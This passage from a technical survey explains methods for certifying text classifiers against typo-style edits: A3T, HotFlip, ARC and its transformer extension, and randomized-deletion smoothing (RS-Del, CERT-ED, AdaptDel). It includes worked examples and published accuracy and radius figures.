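In both A3T and ARC, the user defines the perturbation set with a short specification built from transformations, each written T = (φ, f). The pattern φ matches the substrings that the transformation can change, and the function f returns the possible replacements for each one. For example, to swap neighbouring vowels, φ matches any two vowels in a row and f returns them in reverse order. To delete a character, f returns the empty string.

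A specification lists transformations along with the number of times each may apply:

S = {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)}

The perturbation set contains every text that results from simultaneously replacing non-overlapping pieces of the original that match the patterns, with at most δᵢ pieces for each Tᵢ.

Suppose the text is "cat" and the specification allows one swap of neighbouring letters and one substitution. To keep the list short, each letter has only one replacement, a neighbouring key: c becomes v, a becomes s, and t becomes r. The full perturbation set has eight strings:

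| Edits | Strings |
|---|---|
| None | cat |
| One substitution | vat, cst, car |
| One swap | act, cta |
| One of each | acr, vta |

Without the rule against overlaps, there would be four more strings: "sct", "avt", "cra" and "cts". In each, one letter both moves and changes. The rule ensures that each letter takes part in at most one edit, which the stretched hull requires.

The rule also makes some specifications cover fewer texts than they appear to. An insertion in this language replaces a letter with itself and a new letter, such as "a" with "as". Two insertions after the same letter would overlap, so a limit of two such insertions does not cover every text that is two insertions away in Levenshtein distance. The user can fix this by adding a transformation that inserts two letters together.

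More usefully, the language lets users exclude edits that change the meaning. A transformation could match any word except "not" and replace it with one of its typos, which would keep "not" from becoming "now". But the user has to think of such cases in advance. Exact definitions also make results easier to compare. *perturber* (2026), which describes a library of 68 named text alterations, points out that two robustness studies may use "typos" to mean different edits.

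### HotFlip

A3T searches for harmful edits during training, and one of its two versions uses HotFlip to do so. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this attack for networks whose internal workings the attacker can see.

HotFlip represents each character as a list with one entry per letter of the alphabet, where the entry for the actual letter is 1 and all the others are 0. The gradient of the network's loss then gives a number gᵢ(b) for every position i and letter b, which shows how quickly the loss would rise if that entry grew. Replacing letter a with letter b lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

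gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a)

If the gradient at the first letter of "cat" is 0.2 for c and 0.9 for v, the estimated increase from changing "cat" to "vat" is 0.7. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the estimates for all substitutions, whereas an exact comparison would need a separate run for each.

HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of substitutions, because every later letter in the word moves one place to the right or left. These edits involve more substitutions, so HotFlip divides the estimate by √(2N), where N is the number of substitutions. To combine several edits, it keeps a few of the most promising altered texts at each step and computes new gradients for them.

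The estimates can be wrong because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while a substitution moves an entry from 0 to 1. This probably contributes to the misses that exhaustive checks have found.

HotFlip is a strong attack on undefended networks. When Ebrahimi and colleagues let it change up to 10% of the characters in AG-News texts, it made a character-level classifier mislabel more than 90% of them with at least 90% confidence. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label for a report about Soweto from World to Sci/Tech. People labelled the altered texts almost as accurately as the originals (85.71% versus 87.49%).

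Training on HotFlip's examples lowered the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. This training used only substitutions, because insertions and deletions took much longer to generate.

### How A3T trains a network

Adversarial training tries to minimize a network's loss on the worst member of the perturbation set. A search for that member may miss it and so underestimate the worst-case loss, while interval bounds may overestimate the loss because they include points that match no real text. A3T (augmented abstract adversarial training) uses search for some transformations and interval bounds for others.

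In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, search handles insertions, deletions and swaps, and intervals handle substitutions. For each training text, A3T takes these steps:

1. Search the versions of the text that use only insertions, deletions and swaps, and keep the two with the highest loss.
2. Build a stretched hull around each of these two strings that contains all the permitted substitutions.
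3. Pass the hulls through the network as intervals and take the higher of the two worst-case losses.

As in interval training, the network then minimizes a weighted sum of this loss and its ordinary loss.

The resulting worst-case loss is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Suppose the true value is 2.0, but the search in step 1 leads to a string where the worst substitution gives a loss of only 1.5. The interval estimate for that string might be 1.8, which is too low, or 2.4, which is too high.

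Even an exhaustive search in step 1 would not make the loss an upper bound. A3T chooses its two strings before it considers substitutions, and a string it did not choose might become the most harmful after a letter is substituted. A low loss therefore does not prove that the model is robust on that text, so A3T trains robust models but does not certify them. Its robust accuracies come from running the trained network on every altered text.

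The next table gives these exact figures for character-level networks. Each column combines neighbouring-key substitutions with one other kind of edit, allowing up to two of each on AG-News and one of each on SST-2.

| Training | AG-News, swaps | AG-News, deletions | AG-News, insertions | SST-2, swaps | SST-2, deletions | SST-2, insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60.1% | 62.5% | 59.0% | 23.0% | 25.8% | 24.4% |
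| Against HotFlip | 84.9% | 82.7% | 82.6% | 34.8% | 38.0% | 33.4% |
| A3T with HotFlip | 86.4% | 85.7% | 85.5% | 35.2% | 32.9% | 44.7% |
| A3T with exhaustive search | 86.8% | 86.2% | 86.5% | 48.7% | 44.8% | 55.2% |

On AG-News, A3T with exhaustive search had almost the same accuracy with and without edits, and its accuracy on unedited text was within a percentage point of the 87.5% from normal training. But edits were allowed only near the beginning of each text, so most of the text could not be changed.

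The SST-2 test has no such restriction and is much harder. Under swaps and substitutions, A3T raised robust accuracy from 23.0% to 48.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 77.0% to 70.2%. Still, a model that always gave the same answer would have similar robust accuracy. The results also depend on the choice of search, and A3T with HotFlip did worse than training against HotFlip alone when the edits included deletions.

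Swaps and substitutions both preserve length, so Zhang and colleagues could also train with intervals for both. On AG-News, this gave 86.9% robust accuracy, within 0.1 points of A3T's result. On SST-2, it gave 47.0%, close to A3T's 48.7%, but accuracy on unaltered text fell to 58.8%. Adding search therefore mainly helped preserve accuracy on unaltered text.

### ARC's table of states

A3T's intervals work only if the network's first layer computes weighted sums of the whole text. This rules out recurrent networks, which read a text one symbol at a time. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) introduced ARC ("abstract recursive certification"), which uses this symbol-by-symbol reading to certify them.

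An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is a recurrent network that keeps a list of numbers called its state. At each step, it computes a new state from the old one and the next symbol:

hᵢ = LSTM(xᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

A classifier takes the network's final state as input, and this state has the same size however many symbols the network has processed. Deleting a letter skips a step without changing the state's size, so altered texts of different lengths are easy to compare.

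Altered texts also share beginnings. "Cat" and "car" put the network in the same state after "ca", so it only needs to read those two letters once. ARC organizes this sharing in a table, much like the one for Levenshtein distance. Suppose the attacker may make one deletion and one substitution. Let H(j, d, s) be the set of states that the network can reach after the first j letters of the original, with exactly d deletions and s substitutions so far. Each such set combines three others:

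- keep letter j: start from H(j−1, d, s) and read the letter
- delete it: take H(j−1, d−1, s) unchanged
- substitute it: start from H(j−1, d, s−1) and read a replacement

Other edits follow the same pattern. For an insertion after letter j, ARC starts from the set for letter j−1 with one fewer insertion, then reads letter j and the new letter. For a swap, it starts two letters back and reads the two letters in reverse order. In general, for a transformation that replaces p letters with q new ones, ARC starts p letters back and takes q steps.

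These sets can still become very large, so ARC stores each one as a range for every number in the state and merges the ranges when two routes lead to the same set.

### "Cat" with one deletion and one substitution

A toy network illustrates the whole calculation. Its state is one number, which starts at 0. At each step, the network halves the state and adds the next letter's value, which is 4 for c, 5 for v, 2 for a, 3 for s, 1 for t and 2 for r. The permitted substitutions are the same as before.

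| Edits so far | After c | After a | After t |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | c: 4 | ca: 4 | cat: 3 |
| One deletion | empty: 0 | a, c: 2 to 4 | at, ct, ca: 2 to 4 |
| One substitution | v: 5 | va, cs: 4.5 to 5 | vat, cst, car: 3.25 to 4 |
| One of each | none possible | v, s: 3 to 5 | vt, st, va, cs, ar, cr: 2.5 to 5 |

The strings are there only to make the table easier to follow, since ARC stores just the ranges. The bottom right range has three sources:

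- Keeping the t after "v" or "s" turns the range 3 to 5 into 2.5 to 3.5.
- Deleting the t after "va" or "cs" leaves their range at 4.5 to 5.
- Replacing the t with r after "a" or "c" turns the range 2 to 4 into 3 to 4.

The merged range is 2.5 to 5. It includes 4.2, although no string produces that state.

The last column covers all 13 altered texts, and its ranges together span 2 to 5. If the classifier predicts "animal" whenever the final state is above 1.5, ARC has proved that no permitted edit changes the prediction.

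In a real LSTM, merging loses more information. If one string gives a state of (0, 1) and another gives (1, 0), the merged box also contains (1, 1). The networks in the ARC experiments keep 200 numbers, and ARC computes their ranges at each step with the rules from *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Each rule can only add possible values, so the final box contains the state for every altered text and the certificate is sound.

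The table for "cat" takes 13 steps of the network, while processing the 13 strings separately would take 30. The difference grows quickly with length. Under the same rules, a text of 100 letters has up to 10,101 versions, and processing them all separately would take about a million steps. ARC takes 595 steps, though each is about twice as slow because it computes both ends of every range. Allowing more replacements for each letter adds no steps, since one range covers them all.

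For a text of length L and n transformations with limits δ₁, …, δₙ, the number of steps grows as L · n · δ₁ · … · δₙ. It is proportional to text length, but it rises quickly if the specification has many transformations with large limits.

### What ARC has certified

ARC's definitions apply equally to characters and words, and Zhang (2024) says in *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software* that the method could extend to character edits. However, all of ARC's published experiments use edits to whole words, so there are no measurements for typos.

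The table shows results for LSTMs on SST-2, with up to two edits of each kind. Deletions apply only to common words such as "the" and "of". Normal training gave 84.6% clean accuracy.

| Edits allowed | Normal training, certified | Normal training, exact robust | ARC training, clean | ARC training, certified | ARC training, exact robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete words, replace with synonyms | 4.6% | 68.9% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
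| Duplicate words, replace with synonyms | 0.6% | 55.1% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 64.0% |
| Delete words, duplicate words | 1.2% | 65.2% | 82.6% | 69.4% | 74.6% |

Like other interval methods, ARC can certify very little unless the network has been trained with its bounds. After such training, the share of sentences it certified was within about five percentage points of the share that were truly robust, but the training lowered clean accuracy by two to four points.

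The 58.7% in the middle row comes from Zhang's thesis, which corrects the 55.4% reported in the 2021 paper. The original figure was lower because the paper's program mistakenly included some texts with three duplicated words. This made the perturbation set too large, so the original certificates were still valid.

ARC can also handle sets far too large to enumerate. When Zhang and colleagues raised both limits in the middle row from two to five, some sentences had about 10 billion versions. ARC still certified 41.7% of the test set for a network trained with limits of two. Certifying the whole test set took an average of 3.6 minutes on one graphics processor.

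Another specification, written for film reviews, shows how specific the allowed edits can be. They include replacing "this is" with "it's", deleting "one of" from "one of the most", and doubling an exclamation mark, along with up to two synonym substitutions. ARC certified 74.2% of reviews under these rules.

ARC's networks were more robust than A3T's, but the margin depends on the version of A3T. For duplicated words and synonyms, ARC reached an exact robust accuracy of 64.0%, against 57.7% for A3T with HotFlip and 62.7% for A3T with exhaustive search. The architectures also differed, since A3T used a convolutional network and ARC an LSTM. Zhang and colleagues also combined the two methods, using ARC's bounds for one kind of edit and search for the other. On the same edits, the better combination raised exact robust accuracy to 66.7%, but ARC could then certify far fewer sentences.

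On IMDB, with up to two synonym replacements and no other edits, ARC certified 79.6% of reviews, while SAFER, a method based on random sampling, certified 86.7%. However, SAFER's certificates are probabilistic, with a 1% significance level, and each one requires thousands of runs of the network.

### Would it work for characters?

On SST-2, a character-level LSTM would need about five times as many steps as a word-level one, and each step can widen the ranges. *STR-Cert* (2024) describes this problem in networks that read text from images. When an LSTM outputs the text one character at a time, the bounds get looser as the text gets longer. A transformer that predicts all the characters in parallel avoids this, and its certified accuracy fell more slowly as the permitted changes to the image grew.

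Training may help an LSTM avoid some of this loss. In a small test in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, an LSTM had to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same. The attacker could replace every word in between with any other word. After training with interval bounds, the network had 100% certified accuracy, so it must have learned to carry the first word through the sequence unaffected by the words in between. But these sequences had at most ten words.

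Tighter bounds are another possibility. POPQORN, an earlier verifier for recurrent networks, limits each operation with flat surfaces instead of fixed ranges, as Goyal and colleagues explain. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ARC on 100 sentences, allowing up to three synonyms:

| | ARC | POPQORN |
|---|---|---|
| Time per sentence | 0.17 seconds | 12.7 minutes |
| Certified, network trained with ARC | 67% | 22% |
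| Certified, normally trained network | 5% | 28% |

POPQORN was better on the normally trained network, where fixed ranges are too loose. It scored low on the other network partly because it crashed on 45% of the sentences. It also had to cover a larger set than ARC, because it works with distances around a word's embedding rather than lists of synonyms.

A later verifier, Cert-RNN, uses zonotopes, shapes that can record when two numbers depend on the same source. According to *RNN-Guard* (2023), Cert-RNN is faster and more precise than POPQORN, but both focus on attacks that change the input at only one step. *RNN-Guard* extends certification to attacks on several steps. These verifiers handle numerical changes to an input, not missing or extra symbols. ARC's table could use zonotopes in place of ranges, but its creators left this for future work.

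### Extending ARC to transformers

ARC's table depends on the model reading text from left to right. In BERT, every position uses the whole text, so changing the last letter can change the state at the first position, and altered texts with the same beginning share no states. Decoder-only transformers, the design behind the GPT models, suit ARC better because each position uses only itself and earlier positions. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) adapts ARC to them in a method called ARC-Tran.

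Transformers complicate verification because they add a position-specific vector to each symbol's embedding. Deleting the c from "cat" moves the a from second place to first, which changes the vector added to the a. ARC-Tran therefore stores symbols and positions separately. Each table entry specifies how many insertions and deletions have occurred, so the method can calculate each symbol's new position.

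The other obstacle is attention, which uses all the earlier positions, not just the last state. ARC could store a range for each position, but this would combine different edits. One substitution in the first two letters of "cat" gives either "va" or "cs". Separate ranges for the two positions would also allow "vs", which takes two substitutions.

ARC-Tran solves this by computing attention as a running average. Let uᵢ be the score of position i and vᵢ its value. The method keeps the average so far, fᵢ, and the logarithm of the total weight so far, gᵢ:

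fᵢ = σ(uᵢ − gᵢ₋₁) · vᵢ + σ(gᵢ₋₁ − uᵢ) · fᵢ₋₁

gᵢ = log(exp(gᵢ₋₁) + exp(uᵢ))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). If the earlier positions have a total weight of 1 and the new one has a weight of 3, σ gives the new value three quarters of the weight in the average, as ordinary attention would. The pair (fᵢ, gᵢ) serves the same purpose as an LSTM's state, and ARC can store it in the same kind of table.

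Zhang's thesis reports a test on SST-2 with up to two duplicated words and two synonyms. The transformer reached 79.19% clean accuracy, 64.80% certified accuracy and 72.71% exact robust accuracy, compared with the LSTM's 58.7% certified and 64.0% robust accuracy for the same edits. However, this transformer has only one layer, while GPT-2 small has twelve, and it omits layer normalization, a standard step that rescales values between layers. The running average also processes positions one after another, which loses much of the speed transformers gain from parallel processing.

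## Certificates from random deletion

Interval bounds and ARC follow an edit through the layers of a network, so they get looser as networks get deeper. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's size or design. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common answer. The proof only has to bound how much a few edits can change the distribution of copies.

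Most work on randomized smoothing concerns images and adds random noise to their pixels. Text has no pixels, and insertions and deletions change its length. A group at the University of Melbourne solved both problems by deleting random parts of the input. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and tested it on malware. *CERT-ED* (Huang and colleagues) adapted it to text, and *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) made the share of deleted words depend on the text's length. The first author of all three papers is Zhuoqun Huang, not the Po-Sen Huang who led the 2019 work on interval bounds.

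### A vote among thinned copies

Suppose a spam filter receives the message "win a free prize now". It makes random copies of the message, deleting each word independently with probability p, so one copy might be "win prize" and another "a free now". An ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, labels each copy. The score of a label is the probability that the base classifier gives that label to a random copy. The smoothed classifier chooses the label with the highest score.

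A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible patterns of deletion, so the program estimates the scores from a sample. *CERT-ED* uses 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to calculate the certificate. From the second sample, it calculates a lower limit for the top score and an upper limit for the runner-up's score, at 95% confidence. The samples have to be separate because a label that won by luck would have an inflated score in the sample used to choose it. If the top label differs between the two samples, the certified radius is zero.

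An ordinary classifier does badly on texts with most of their words missing, so the researchers train the base classifier on copies with words randomly deleted. The text experiments use RoBERTa as the base classifier. Its subword tokenizer runs after the deletion step, so the tokenizer counts as part of the black-box classifier.

### Why a few edits cannot swing the vote

Suppose an attacker inserts a space, so that the message becomes "win a fr ee prize now". The longest common subsequence of the two messages is the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order. Here it is "win a prize now", which leaves out one word of the original ("free") and two of the altered message ("fr" and "ee").

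At a deletion rate of 90%, a copy of the original lacks "free" with probability 0.9. A copy of the altered message lacks both "fr" and "ee" with probability 0.9² = 0.81. In both cases, what remains is a random thinning of "win a prize now". Because the program deletes each word independently, the two messages produce these thinnings in the same proportions. (At this rate most copies of such a short message are empty, but the arithmetic is the same for a long one.)

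Let q be the share of thinnings of "win a prize now" that the base classifier labels as spam. Then

spam score of the original = 0.9q + a number from 0 to 0.1

spam score of the altered message = 0.81q + a number from 0 to 0.19

If the original's spam score is 0.95, then q is at least (0.95 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.944. The altered message's spam score is then at least 0.81 × 0.944 ≈ 0.765, so the label is still spam. This calculation uses nothing about the classifier except its score on the original.

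The same argument works for any two texts x and x′. Let a be the number of words of x outside a longest common subsequence, and b the number of words of x′ outside it. For every label,

score(x) = pᵃ · q + R, where R lies between 0 and 1 − pᵃ

score(x′) = pᵇ · q + R′, where R′ lies between 0 and 1 − pᵇ

If x′ differs from x by r substitutions, a and b are equal and at most r, so no score can change by more than 1 − pʳ. In the worst case, the top label loses this much and the runner-up gains it. The label therefore cannot change as long as

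top score − runner-up score > 2(1 − pʳ)

Solving for r gives the certified radius in *CERT-ED*:

r = ⌊ log_p ( (2 + runner-up score − top score) / 2 ) ⌋

The program uses the lower limit for the top label's score and the upper limit for the runner-up's. The formula also covers insertions, deletions and any mixture of edits, because substitutions do the most harm. At a deletion rate of 90%, a label needs a lead of more than 20 percentage points to be safe from one substitution, but only about 11 points for one insertion and 10 for one deletion.

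### The ceiling on the radius

The next table applies the formula to a classifier with two labels, leaving out sampling error.

| Top score | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 75% | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 90% | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 100% | 3 | 6 | 13 |

Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 3, 6 or 13. The probability that a copy contains none of r replaced words is pʳ. At a 90% deletion rate, this is 0.53 for six words and 0.48 for seven. With seven replaced words, most copies could therefore contain at least one, and the proof must allow for the classifier getting all of those copies wrong. Taking more samples doesn't increase the maximum radius. Only a higher deletion rate does, and it leaves fewer words for the classifier to use.

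The ceiling is much higher if the attacker can only insert words, as when a spammer pads a message with harmless ones. The original is then the received message with some words missing, and Huang and colleagues give a separate formula for this case. If the model classifies all 4,000 copies of the received message as spam at a 90% deletion rate, the formula covers about 60 inserted words.

Proofs for randomized smoothing usually find the exact worst case with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues found this intractable for edit distance, and they describe their own bound as loose. The bound is looser for more repetitive sequences. If an attacker deletes one byte from a file of 1,000 identical bytes, the bound at a 90% deletion rate allows for a 10% change in the mix of copies, but the true change is about 0.4%, because the copies differ only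 in length. The bound is nearly exact when the replaced words occur once in the text and their replacements are new to it, because a copy containing any of these words can come from only one of the two texts, the original or the edited one. In that case, certifying a larger radius would require more information about the classifier.

The certificate also applies to the exact scores, but a deployed system would use a vote of perhaps 1,000 copies. For an altered text at the edge of the radius, the exact lead may be tiny, so a sampled vote could produce the wrong label.

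### Bytes in malware

The proof works for any unit, and *RS-Del* uses bytes. Its base classifier is MalConv, a network that reads a whole program file as a sequence of bytes and labels it malicious or benign. The table shows results for Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs. The last column gives the radius that a unanimous vote with exact scores would produce.

| Deletion rate | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius, in bytes | Ceiling |
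|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median is at or very near the ceiling in every row, so the vote on a typical file must be almost unanimous. Such high deletion rates are possible because the files are long. The median radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of the file, so a typical file is probably around 250,000 bytes. Deleting 99.5% of a file that size still leaves about 1,250 bytes.

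At that rate, the smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 91% for up to 128 byte edits. Checking every combination of edits within that limit would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs of the classifier. For comparison, Huang and colleagues ran a set of rules for YARA, a widely used tool that searches files for suspicious patterns. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could evade most of these rules with edits that the certificate covers.

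The results were worse on VTFeed, a collection of files from the scanning service VirusTotal. A 99% deletion rate lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9% and gave a median radius of 68 bytes.

A filter can label a file malicious even if only a minority of its copies look malicious, because attackers want malware to pass as benign and have little reason to do the reverse. By lowering the threshold this way, the researchers raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the 99.5% rate, without changing the accuracy. By the formula, a radius of 582 requires a threshold of about 5% of the votes. A file then needs at least 95% of the votes to be labeled benign, so the radius for benign files can't be much above ten bytes.

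### Words in text

*CERT-ED* deletes whole words and counts its radius in words, so one edit can replace a word with any other string. The table gives accuracy on unaltered text, followed by the median certified radius. LUN is a dataset of reliable and unreliable news, and SatNews is a dataset for telling satire from real news.

| Data | Average words | No deletion | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
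|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 94.84% | 93.33%, 2 | 91.72%, 3 | 87.75%, 3 | 25.05%, 0 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 228 | 98.02% | 97.81%, 3 | 97.81%, 6 | 97.81%, 10 | 84.19%, 25 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.47% | 89.60%, 1 | 88.26%, 2 | 85.58%, 3 | 68.02%, 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.16% | 98.85%, 3 | 98.28%, 6 | 96.11%, 10 | 86.89%, 19 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.22% | 95.60%, 2 | 93.18%, 5 | 92.07%, 8 | 85.81%, 16 |

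A 95% deletion rate leaves two words of an average AG-News item and 19 of an average SatNews article. Mainly for this reason, Huang and colleagues choose an 80% rate for AG-News, which gives 93.33% accuracy and a median radius of 2, and a 95% rate for SatNews, which gives 92.07% accuracy and a median radius of 8. At 99%, most copies of an AG-News item are empty, and accuracy falls to that of guessing among four topics.

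The certified radius depends on more than length. IMDB reviews are about as long as the emails, but at a 90% deletion rate their median radius is 2, compared with 6 for the emails, the maximum possible at that rate. A few random words often show that an email is spam, but they may not include the one word that makes a review negative. A 50% deletion rate gave a median radius of zero on all five collections. At that rate, the formula needs a unanimous vote to certify even one edit, and a sample can never prove that the vote is unanimous.

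*CERT-ED* also compares deletion with RanMASK, which replaces random words with a mask symbol and certifies only against substitutions. Deletion was generally more accurate on the four collections of longer texts, perhaps because long runs of masks make the text harder to classify. Masking did better at high rates on the short AG-News items, since it preserves the positions of the remaining words.

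### From a word radius to a character radius

One typo usually changes one word, but a typo that involves a space can change two:

| Character edit | Example | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a letter | "prize" → "prjze" | one substitution |
| Inserting a space | "prize" → "pri ze" | one substitution, one insertion |
| Replacing a letter with a space | "prize" → "pr ze" | one substitution, one insertion |
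| Deleting a space | "free prize" → "freeprize" | one substitution, one deletion |
| Replacing a space with a letter | "free prize" → "freexprize" | one substitution, one deletion |

Each character insertion, deletion or substitution amounts to at most two word edits, so k character edits amount to at most 2k word edits, and a word radius of r guarantees a character radius of at least ⌊r/2⌋. The same limit holds for swaps of neighbouring characters, which change one word if both characters are letters and two if one is a space, as when "free prize" becomes "fre eprize".

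The median word radius of 8 on SatNews therefore covers any four character edits in an article. If the attacker leaves the spaces alone, it covers any number of typos in up to eight words. The median word radius of 2 on AG-News covers any one character edit. A word radius of 1 covers a misspelled word but not an inserted space, so its guaranteed character radius is zero. With a unanimous vote, the maximum character radius is 1, 3 and 6 at deletion rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, respectively.

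*CERT-ED* includes one attack with misspellings, DeepWordBug, which picks the words that most affect the classifier's prediction and alters characters in them. It can misspell more words than the certificates cover. The accuracies below are for a 90% deletion rate.

| Data | RoBERTa after the attack | CERT-ED after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 43.5% | 56.9% |
| IMDB | 30.0% | 49.9% |
| SpamAssassin | 80.2% | 94.3% |
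| LUN | 78.5% | 93.3% |
| SatNews | 61.4% | 81.8% |

Deletion helped on every dataset, though AG-News and IMDB remained easy to attack. The test slightly favoured the smoothed classifier, because attacks that took more than ten minutes counted as failures and voting makes each attempt slower.

### Deleting characters instead of words

Deleting single characters instead of words would give a radius in characters, with no need to halve it. At a 90% deletion rate, the ceiling would be six character edits instead of three. But the classifier would see only about 24 letters of a 240-character AG-News item, scattered across different words, whereas deleting words leaves three or four whole words.

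Huang and colleagues mention this option in *CERT-ED* but don't test it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested it in an appendix to their 2025 paper, using their small character-level networks, a 90% deletion rate, and the recommended 1,000 and 4,000 samples.

| Data | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with deletion | Certified accuracy, one character edit | Certified accuracy, two character edits |
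|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 69.95% | 59.17% | 22.40% | 4.86% |
| AG-News | 74.80% | 48.20% | 4.60% | 0.90% |
| IMDB | 60.60% | 48.36% | 33.67% | 18.43% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 75.33% | 62.67% | 57.33% |

Their own deterministic method, which uses Lipschitz bounds, certified more texts on AG-News and Fake-News but fewer on SST-2 and IMDB. The IMDB averages are unreliable because results varied greatly between networks.

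This test probably underestimates how well character deletion can work. The networks came from the experiments with Lipschitz bounds, apparently without retraining on thinned text, and *RS-Del* warns that smoothing generally works poorly with ordinary training. A larger model trained on thinned text might do much better, especially on long documents. The Fake-News results support this, since those articles are long and 57.33% of them kept a certificate for two edits even without suitable training.

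### A deletion rate that depends on length

With a fixed rate, a collection of mixed lengths gets a poor compromise. A rate that suits an average email leaves a short one nearly empty and a long one with far more words than the classifier needs. *AdaptDel* instead sets the rate for a text of n words to

ψ(n) = max(p_min, 1 − k/n)

where p_min is a minimum rate. On average, a long text keeps k words, whatever its length. Huang and colleagues choose k so that a text of average length has the minimum rate. On IMDB with a minimum of 90%, k is 23. A review of 460 words then has a deletion rate of 95%, and one of 2,300 words has a rate of 99%.

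The proof is harder when the deletion rate rises with the length of the text, because inserting a word then raises the rate slightly. The original and altered texts still share a common subsequence, but they no longer produce its thinnings in the same proportions, since a higher rate makes longer thinnings rarer and shorter ones more common.

The certificate must hold even if the top label's votes came from the thinnings whose probability fell by the largest factor. This worst case is easy to compute because all thinnings with the same number of words change in probability by the same factor. For a higher deletion rate, the program assigns thinnings to the top label, longest first, until they account for its known score, then adds up their probabilities at the new rate. A similar calculation gives an upper limit on the runner-up's score.

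These limits depend only on the scores, the lengths of the two texts and the length of their common subsequence, so the program can check every mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions without listing any altered texts. It raises r until some mixture fails. This search takes less than 5% of the total running time.

A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. The table compares both versions with *CERT-ED* at a fixed 90% rate. It gives the accuracy on unaltered text and the mean certified radius in words. Yelp is a collection of reviews with one to five stars. RoBERTa scores 69.25% on it without deletion.

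| Data | Fixed rate | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.57%, 0.75 | 56.98%, 0.99 | 56.22%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.26%, 2.35 | 87.99%, 2.86 | 88.06%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.81%, 5.03 | 97.73%, 6.25 | 96.93%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.20%, 4.94 | 97.88%, 5.65 | 95.09%, 10.69 |

Huang and colleagues report that their methods increase the mean radius by more than 50% on average, but the gains vary widely. AdaptDel raised the radius by 14% to 32%, depending on the collection. AdaptDel+ more than doubled it on SpamAssassin and LUN, but raised it by only 3% on Yelp, where accuracy also fell by more than two points.

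### What "30 orders of magnitude" means

*AdaptDel* also reports an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in certified cardinality, the number of different texts within the certified radius. *CERT-ED* introduced this measure to compare its certificates with RanMASK's, because a radius of six edits of any kind covers many more texts than a radius of six substitutions. On SpamAssassin, both methods have a median radius of 6 at a 90% rate, but the median cardinality is at least 10^38.66 for deletion and 10^37.49 for masking, a factor of at least 15.

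The numbers are so large because each edit can use any word from an assumed vocabulary of 50,265. A 228-word email has about 23 million versions within one word edit. Each further edit multiplies the count by several million, and nearly all of the resulting texts are nonsense.

The largest gain comes from AdaptDel+ on SpamAssassin, where the median cardinality rose from 10^38.66 to 10^72.74. This increase of 34 orders of magnitude amounts to only about five more word edits, or two or three more character edits.

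Most of the gap also comes from deleting more words, which the fixed-rate method can do too. With a fixed deletion rate of 95% instead of 90%, *CERT-ED* reaches 10^67.04 on the same emails and its accuracy stays at 97.81%, compared with 96.93% for AdaptDel+. The remaining gap is less than six orders of magnitude, or about one word edit. On LUN, the gap is also between five and six orders of magnitude, and AdaptDel+ is again about one point less accurate.

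### The cost in model calls

Each certified prediction takes 5,000 runs of the classifier. A prediction without a certificate takes 1,000 if the system uses a vote of the same size. Unlike in an exhaustive check, the number of runs doesn't grow with the radius.

Each run of the model is also shorter because deletion leaves less text to process. At a 90% deletion rate, the 5,000 copies together contain as many words as 500 copies of the full text. On one A100 graphics processor, certification at that rate took 2.4 seconds for an average AG-News item and 5.8 seconds for a SatNews article. RanMASK, which keeps the text at full length, took 4.0 and 17.8 seconds. AdaptDel+ took about 2 seconds per text on each of its four collections because it deletes so much from long texts, but tuning it took another 8 to 12 hours per collection.

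The method is practical for filtering a modest number of emails with RoBERTa. With a large language model, the user would pay for several hundred times as much input as for an ordinary prediction. The method needs only the model's answers, so it could work through a commercial API, but most models offered this way have not been trained on texts with 90% of the words missing.

### Other kinds of random alteration

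Some smoothing methods that allow for insertions and deletions don't cover edit distance. Text-CRS (2024) shuffles the positions of words and limits their total movement. Deleting the first word of a text shifts every later word, so the total movement can be nearly twice the number of words, and the certificate allows at most half of that. Huang and colleagues calculate that, for any text of more than two words, the Text-CRS certificates don't cover even one arbitrary insertion or deletion.

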